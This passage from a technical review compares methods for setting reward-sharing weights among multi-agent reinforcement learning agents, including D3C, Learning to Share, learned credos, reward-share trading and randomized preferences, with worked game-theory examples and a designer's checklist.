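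Amir and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Specialists have an advantage if a task's score rises when the same total effort comes from fewer agents, unless the best plan for identical agents is to put all their effort into one task. Specialists have no advantage if a task's score is higher when the agents contribute evenly. With at least as many agents as tasks, the rule from the example of cleaning and picking gives a gain of (*M* − 1)/*M* for *M* tasks, or 0.75 for four. Trained agents reached the predicted gains in simple games with four agents and four tasks.

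The prediction also held in more complex games. In a game of tag, two chasers pursued two runners. When the team earned a reward only for catching both runners, chasers with separate neural networks scored 3.47 points more than chasers that shared one. When catching either runner was enough, those with separate networks scored 0.30 points less. In a football exercise, separate networks helped when the reward encouraged one agent to go for the ball and the other to block an opponent, but made no clear difference when the reward did not favour a division of labour.

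This may explain why Clean Up favours specialists more than Harvest does. In Clean Up, the group needs two jobs done in different places, and an agent that does both loses time walking between them. Harvest has one main job, picking apples without stripping the patches, and every agent can do it the same way. The theory does not apply exactly to either game, because Amir and colleagues studied only team rewards and left open how the rules for moving between states affect the value of diversity.

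Their results also show that agents can specialise without having different objectives. Every agent in their experiments had the same reward, so the gains came entirely from differences in behaviour. Specialising did not always require separate networks either. In a game where agents had to reach different goals, those that shared one network at first did worse than those with separate networks, because they all headed for the same place. Once they could sense one another from far enough away, they chose different goals and did equally well. If the aim of a mixed population is to divide labour, a designer may be able to achieve this more simply by letting agents see what the others are doing.

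Amir and colleagues assume that all the agents have the same abilities. They note that agents with different abilities often need to behave differently, whatever the reward. None of the SVO experiments covered agents with different abilities either. McKee and colleagues gave equally capable agents different preferences at random, without trying to match an agent's preference to its situation.

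## Setting a separate weight for each agent

A designer needs some way of choosing weights that suit each agent. The linear program for g* needs a complete payoff table, which games like Cleanup do not have. Researchers have instead had agents learn their weights, trade them, or train under many different weights.

### Lowering the price of anarchy

In *D3C* ("decentralized, differentiable, dynamic compromise"), Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022) give each agent control of its own row of a transfer matrix. They work with costs, which are negative rewards. Each agent starts by keeping 99 per cent of its own cost and adjusts its row while it learns to play.

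The aim is to lower the price of anarchy, the ratio of the worst equilibrium's total cost to the lowest possible total. In one test, four drivers can take either of two routes. They split evenly, and each trip takes 65 minutes. A new link road then opens, and using it saves each driver time whatever the others do. All four take it, which congests the shared roads, and each trip takes 80 minutes. The price of anarchy is 80/65, or about 1.23.

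A two-player game from the same paper shows how sharing lowers this number. Each player chooses an effort *x*, and its cost is *x*² + (1 − *y*)², where *y* is the other player's effort. Selfish players make no effort and have a cost of 1 each. Their total cost is lowest when both choose 1/2, which gives each a cost of 1/2, so the price of anarchy is 2. If each player keeps a fraction *s* of its own cost and passes the rest to the other, its best choice of effort is 1 − *s*. The price of anarchy falls to 1.25 at *s* = 3/4 and to 1 at *s* = 1/2.

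Calculating the price of anarchy exactly requires finding every equilibrium and the best outcome, which is impractical in most learned games. Gemp and colleagues therefore consider only the outcomes along the path of the next training step. For small steps, they proved an upper limit on this local price of anarchy that depends mainly on how fast the agents' costs are rising. Each agent can estimate its own part of the limit, so it keeps its current weights while its cost is falling and changes them when its cost rises.

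In games where the agents see only their rewards, each one applies the rule by trial and error:

1. It shifts its weights slightly in a random direction and keeps the new weights for 5 to 10 training steps.
2. It compares its average return with that of the previous trial.
3. If the return fell, it moves its original weights in the opposite direction.

The published settings for Coins, Cleanup and HarvestPatch weaken this rule considerably. They add 100 to the measured fall per step, so an agent changes its weights after every trial unless its return has risen by at least 500 points. In those games the method is closer to a noisy search than to a rule that keeps successful weights.

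Letting agents adjust their own weights still helped. In the traffic network, the drivers' total time came close to the lowest possible. In Coins, an agent gets 1 point for any coin, but the other agent loses 2 if the coin is its colour. The agents' return came close to that of a pair with the team reward, although they sometimes went back to taking each other's coins before cooperating again. In Cleanup, groups with the team reward always settled into three pickers and two cleaners, while agents that adjusted their own weights took turns at both jobs and all earned something. In HarvestPatch, the agents made slow progress.

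The clearest case for separate weights is a small election game. Two parties have two candidates each, and candidates who attack a colleague hurt their own party. After training, each candidate's row of weights assigned about 0.46 to the candidate itself, 0.46 to its colleague and 0.04 to each rival. The agents had learned which candidates were on the same team without being told. A common weight could not have produced this result, because it treats a colleague and a rival alike.

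The method has two weaknesses that better settings would not remove. First, it looks only one step ahead. Gemp and colleagues give a two-player game in which agents that already have the team reward still end at the worse of two stable outcomes from 3/7 of random starting points. Second, adding the same amount to every cost changes the price of anarchy without changing the choices agents face. In the traffic example, adding 100 minutes to every trip would lower it from 1.23 to 1.09. The practical update rule avoids the second problem by using the change in cost instead of a ratio.

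### Sharing with neighbours

In large groups, most agents barely affect one another. *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent RL* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2021) therefore lets agents share rewards only with their neighbours in a network. Each agent has a sharing policy and an acting policy. The sharing policy uses the observed situation to set what fraction of its reward the agent keeps and what fraction goes to each neighbour. The acting policy chooses the agent's action in the game, taking into account the fractions the agent is receiving. The two policies are trained in turn, the acting policy to increase the agent's reward after sharing and the sharing policy to increase the whole group's total reward.

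In the first test, two agents start near the middle of a corridor with a goal at each end and one between them. The middle goal is closer, but if both go for it, only one gets the point. Selfish agents both went for the middle goal and averaged about 0.5 each. With learned sharing, one agent at first gave its whole reward to the other. This removed the temptation for both to take the middle goal, and they soon learned to take the far goals.

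The other tests had more agents. In Jungle, 20 agents look for food worth 1 point. They can also gain 2 points by attacking another agent, which then loses 4. In the traffic tests, each agent controls the lights at one junction and loses points for queues. The table compares learned weights with fixed weights and with the same acting method without sharing. The last column gives a rough estimate of the best possible result.

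| Test | No sharing | Fixed weights | Learned weights | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jungle: reward per step | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Grid of 36 junctions: red lights per junction | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Shenzhen, 33 junctions: red lights per junction | 2.02 | 1.94 | 1.71 | 1.50 |

Fixed weights made little difference in any of these tests, while learned weights closed half to three-quarters of the gap between no sharing and the estimated best result. In the traffic grid, most junctions kept less of their own reward during the two rush periods, and junctions at the edge behaved differently from those inside.

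These results do not show how much of the gain came from giving agents different weights, because the learned weights also changed from moment to moment, while the fixed weights were constant and the same for every agent. To separate the two effects, Yi and colleagues would have needed a comparison condition in which each junction kept its own average weight throughout.

### Self, team and system

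David Radke and his colleagues proposed a simpler description of an agent's weights, which they call its credo. A credo consists of three fractions, adding up to 1, that divide the agent's concern between itself, its team and the whole system. An agent in a large group then has three numbers to set instead of one for every other agent.

In *Dynamic Reward Sharing to Enhance Learning in the Context of Multiagent Teams*, Tilbury and Radke (2025) let each agent learn its own credo. Agents put the team and system fractions of their reward into common pools. Each agent then receives a share of each pool in proportion to the fraction it contributed, so the total reward stays the same.

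Under this rule, an agent that earns nothing can get more from the pool just by raising its fraction. Suppose two agents share only through the system pool. The first earns 10 points and pays in 60 per cent, while the second earns nothing and has a fraction of 20 per cent. The pool holds 6 points, of which the second agent gets a quarter, or 1.5. If it raised its fraction to 100 per cent, it would get 3.75 and still pay nothing in. That suits a full-time cleaner in Cleanup, whose work would otherwise go unrewarded, but an idle agent could claim the same amount.

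Tilbury and Radke tested six agents in Cleanup, in three teams of two. Every 96 episodes, each agent could adjust its credo to raise its own reward after sharing. All six began by sharing everything with the whole system. They ended with different weights and earned 34.2 per cent more than a group that kept the starting weights. They earned slightly less than a group that shared only within teams, but divided the reward more equally.

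The researchers then froze the learned weights and trained new agents with them. These agents earned the most, slightly more than the team-sharing group, and their rewards were much more equal. Changing the weights during training therefore seems useful mainly for finding good ones. However, the comparison groups shared everything with the system, everything with the team, or nothing. None used a common weight near s*, which Willis and colleagues had found to do better than the team reward in their version of the game. A well-chosen common weight might therefore have done as well as the learned weights.

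A designer can also search for reward functions across generations of agents. Willis and colleagues mention using a genetic algorithm to improve a neural network that shapes the agents' rewards, the approach of *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (Wang and colleagues, 2019). A genetic algorithm keeps the candidates that score best, makes slightly altered copies of them and repeats the process. The credit assignment problem arises here too, over generations instead of steps. If the algorithm scores each agent by the apples it collects, it will discard the reward functions that make agents clean, but if it scores the whole group, it will also keep the reward functions of idle agents in successful groups.

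### Trading shares in rewards

The methods so far prescribe how agents adjust their weights. *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (Kölle, Matheis and colleagues, 2023) instead lets agents trade stakes in each other's rewards, an idea taken from the stock market. It begins with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player loses 1 point if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. A player who defects alone loses nothing, while the other loses 3. Defecting therefore gains a player 1 point and takes 2 from the other, so the common threshold is *s* = 2/3.

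When the researchers imposed an equal split, both agents learned to cooperate. When each agent could choose in every round whether to share, and sharing took effect only if both agreed, they learned to defect. An agent whose partner shares and cooperates loses 1 point if it also shares and cooperates, but nothing if it defects and refuses to share.

Trading worked better. In each round, an agent could offer to swap half of its own reward for half of the other's, or to swap back. The trade went ahead only if both agreed. The agents drifted towards mutual defection at first but eventually learned to cooperate, probably because neither could undo a trade alone, so a swap committed both for later rounds. With smaller trades of 10 per cent, cooperation held when the agents kept about 40 per cent of their own reward, although the threshold suggests they could have kept 60 per cent and still cooperated.

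Before each episode in a small version of Cleanup, each of two agents chose what share of its own reward to keep, and the higher share applied to both. One agent learned to clean and the other to pick. Their combined reward reached only about 11, and Kölle and colleagues could not tell whether it was stable.

When two agents trade this way, they choose a common weight rather than separate ones, because they always swap equal fractions and so keep the same share. The rule in Cleanup has the same effect. In a larger group, agents could trade different amounts with different partners, but they would then need prices, since a stake in a good picker's reward is worth more than a stake in a cleaner's. Kölle and colleagues suggest using a broker to set these prices and leave this to later work.

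### Varying the weights during training

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, used separate weights to prepare agents for a game without reward sharing. Before each training episode, he divided the agents into random groups and gave them random weights on the rewards of their group. Each agent saw these weights with random noise added, and the amount of noise varied between agents. In the final test, each agent knew that it was playing only for its own reward.

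The noise is meant to make agents watch what others do. An agent that knows its partner is a friend can cooperate regardless of how the partner behaves, but one that is unsure has to work it out from the partner's behaviour, and so learns to respond to it.

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that lasted ten rounds on average, selfishly trained agents always defected. Agents trained with random weights cooperated with one another, even though they no longer shared any reward, and defected more often against a partner that always defected. Agents trained on a summed reward lacked this protection when Piche and colleagues paired them with greedy ones. When Baker trained agents in teams that shared all reward equally, with no noise, they never learned to reciprocate.

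He also tested whether agents would form teams. In one game, five agents each choose a partner. Two agents that choose each other get 2 points each, while an agent whose choice is not returned loses 2. Selfish agents gave up and earned nothing, but those trained with random weights formed lasting pairs. In a survival game with enough food for two of three agents, two often joined forces against the third, which in some runs suffered up to 90 per cent of the deaths. The average reward rose, but the pair's cooperation harmed the agent left out.

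The method was slow in the survival game, where 1,000 rounds of updates took about 3.8 million episodes. Agents also formed less reliable teams than the game allowed, and Baker tested only small groups. He reports that the method found cooperative outcomes in Cleanup and Harvest as well.

### How the methods differ

| Method | When weights change | Who sets them | Information needed | Total reward conserved |
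|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemp and colleagues | Throughout training | Each agent | Everyone's rewards | Yes |
| Yi and colleagues | At every step | Each agent | Neighbours' rewards and weights | Yes |
| Tilbury and Radke | Every 96 episodes, or fixed once found | Each agent | Rewards and weights of the team and the system | Yes |
| Evolved reward functions | Between generations | The designer | Scores of many trained agents | Not necessarily |
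| Kölle and colleagues | When both agents agree, or before each episode | The agents jointly | The partner's rewards and the current stakes | Yes |
| Baker | Every training episode | The designer, at random | A noisy view of the weights | No sharing after training |

The methods with local control need no central planner, but they still depend on agents reporting their rewards honestly. This is not a problem when one designer trains the whole group, but if the agents have different owners, an agent could report less than it earned and keep the difference. Conserving the total reward also matters mainly when agents have different owners.

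Weights that change at every step can adapt to changing conditions, such as rush-hour traffic. But they also make learning less stable, because both an agent's own goal and the behaviour of the agents around it keep changing. Tilbury and Radke's results suggest freezing the weights once the agents have found good ones, at least where conditions stay the same.

### Would self-interested agents agree?

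Agents from different owners need a reason to share. *The Sharer's Dilemma in Collective Adaptive Systems of Self-Interested Agents* (Belzner, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) starts with a case in which sharing is easy to justify. A blue coin is worth 2 points to the blue agent and 1 to the yellow agent. If both go for it, each gets it half the time, so blue expects 1 point and yellow expects 0.5. If yellow leaves the coin to blue and blue gives yellow 0.75 of its 2 points, blue keeps 1.25 and both are better off.

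Their main experiments show how this goes wrong in a larger group. Between 10 and 100 producers choose how much to produce, and too much production lowers everyone's reward. Each producer can also give away part of its reward, which is split equally among the others. The group earned more when more producers shared, but those that did not share earned more than those that did.

The sharing rule explains much of this. In a group of ten, every gift is split equally among the other nine agents, including any that give nothing. The giver also chooses the amount separately instead of sharing a fixed fraction of what it earns, so the recipients have little reason to help it. Belzner and colleagues call their rule an arbitrary choice. A contract that pays only its own members would avoid rewarding agents that give nothing.

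Even with such a contract, agents can be better off not signing. In the five-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each cooperator gives 0.75 points to every other player, and a defector takes 1 point. Players who sign a contract can keep just under 3/7 of their reward and split the rest among themselves, which is enough to make every signer cooperate, however many have signed.

| Number who sign | Each signer gets | Each non-signer gets |
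|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | – |

If all five players are about to sign, any one of them would rather stay out and get 4 points instead of 3. If four are about to sign, any one of those four would also rather stay out. If only three are, a player that left would expect the other two to give up on the contract, since they would each get less than the 1 point they could have without it. The likely result is three signers and a total of 11 points out of a possible 15. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs solves this problem, because a player that refuses then gets 1 point instead of 3.

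That clause is not enough in Chicken, where a player who is confident the other will cooperate has no reason to sign. If both are that confident, both refuse to sign and defect, which is the worst outcome for each.

Separate weights can sometimes solve this. Suppose that without a contract, the row player is sure to defect and the column player expects to give in, so they get 4 points and 1 point. If the row player instead keeps 80 per cent of its reward, the column player keeps 35 per cent, and each gives the rest to the other, both do best by cooperating and get 4.35 and 1.65 points. Both gain, whereas a common weight would have left the row player with 3. But the contract rewards stubbornness, so each player has a reason to look determined to defect before negotiations begin.

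Agents also have to keep their weights after the others adapt. A player that controls its own weights can share until its partner cooperates and then stop. In some games, this leaves the player worse off. Gemp and colleagues prove that in their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that share do better than selfish ones in the same group. With three players, each has a loss of about 1.33 if all share and 2 if none does. If one is selfish, its loss is 2.5 and the other two each have a loss of 1.5. The selfish player does worse because each player decides separately how much to help each of the others, so the two that share can help only each other. In Cleanup, agents cannot exclude a free rider this way because a clean river helps everyone.

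When rewards are negative, the difficulty is reversed. A driver that could pass on 40 per cent of its travel time would gladly do so, and the other drivers would have to bear it. Gemp and colleagues compare this to stealing and note that their method has no negotiation stage in which an agent could refuse.

### Choosing a method

For a designer who trains the whole group, these results suggest starting with the simplest weights and adding detail only when it helps:

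1. **Try a common weight first.** Put all rewards on the same scale, check that the game is a dilemma and estimate s*. If the agents have the same abilities, the same temptations and the same effect on one another, a common weight is probably enough. Different roles alone do not call for separate weights, since agents with a common weight can divide the work.
2. **Use weights by type if the agents differ in known ways.** In a group of seven where two agents have weaker cleaning tools, the designer can give each type its own retained share, which means two numbers to tune. If it matters who receives the reward, four numbers describe what an agent of each type gives to each other agent of either type. A full transfer matrix would have 42.
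3. **Learn the weights if the differences are unknown or keep changing.** Learning to Share suits networks in which agents mainly affect their neighbours, and a credo suits groups with established teams. D3C assumes neither, but every agent has to know everyone's rewards. If the agents will later meet strangers that do not share, Baker's random weights are a better preparation than any fixed set.
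4. **Test whether the match matters.** Freeze the learned weights and train new agents on them. Compare the result with the best common weight, and with the same weights dealt out to the agents at random. If the random assignment does just as well, matching weights to agents has added nothing.

If the agents have different owners, the owners also have to agree on a contract that sets the weights. Each owner must expect to do better with the contract than without it, which can require separate weights even when the agents are identical, as in Chicken. The contract should take effect only when everyone has signed, include a way to check the reported rewards, and prevent any one party from changing its weights alone.
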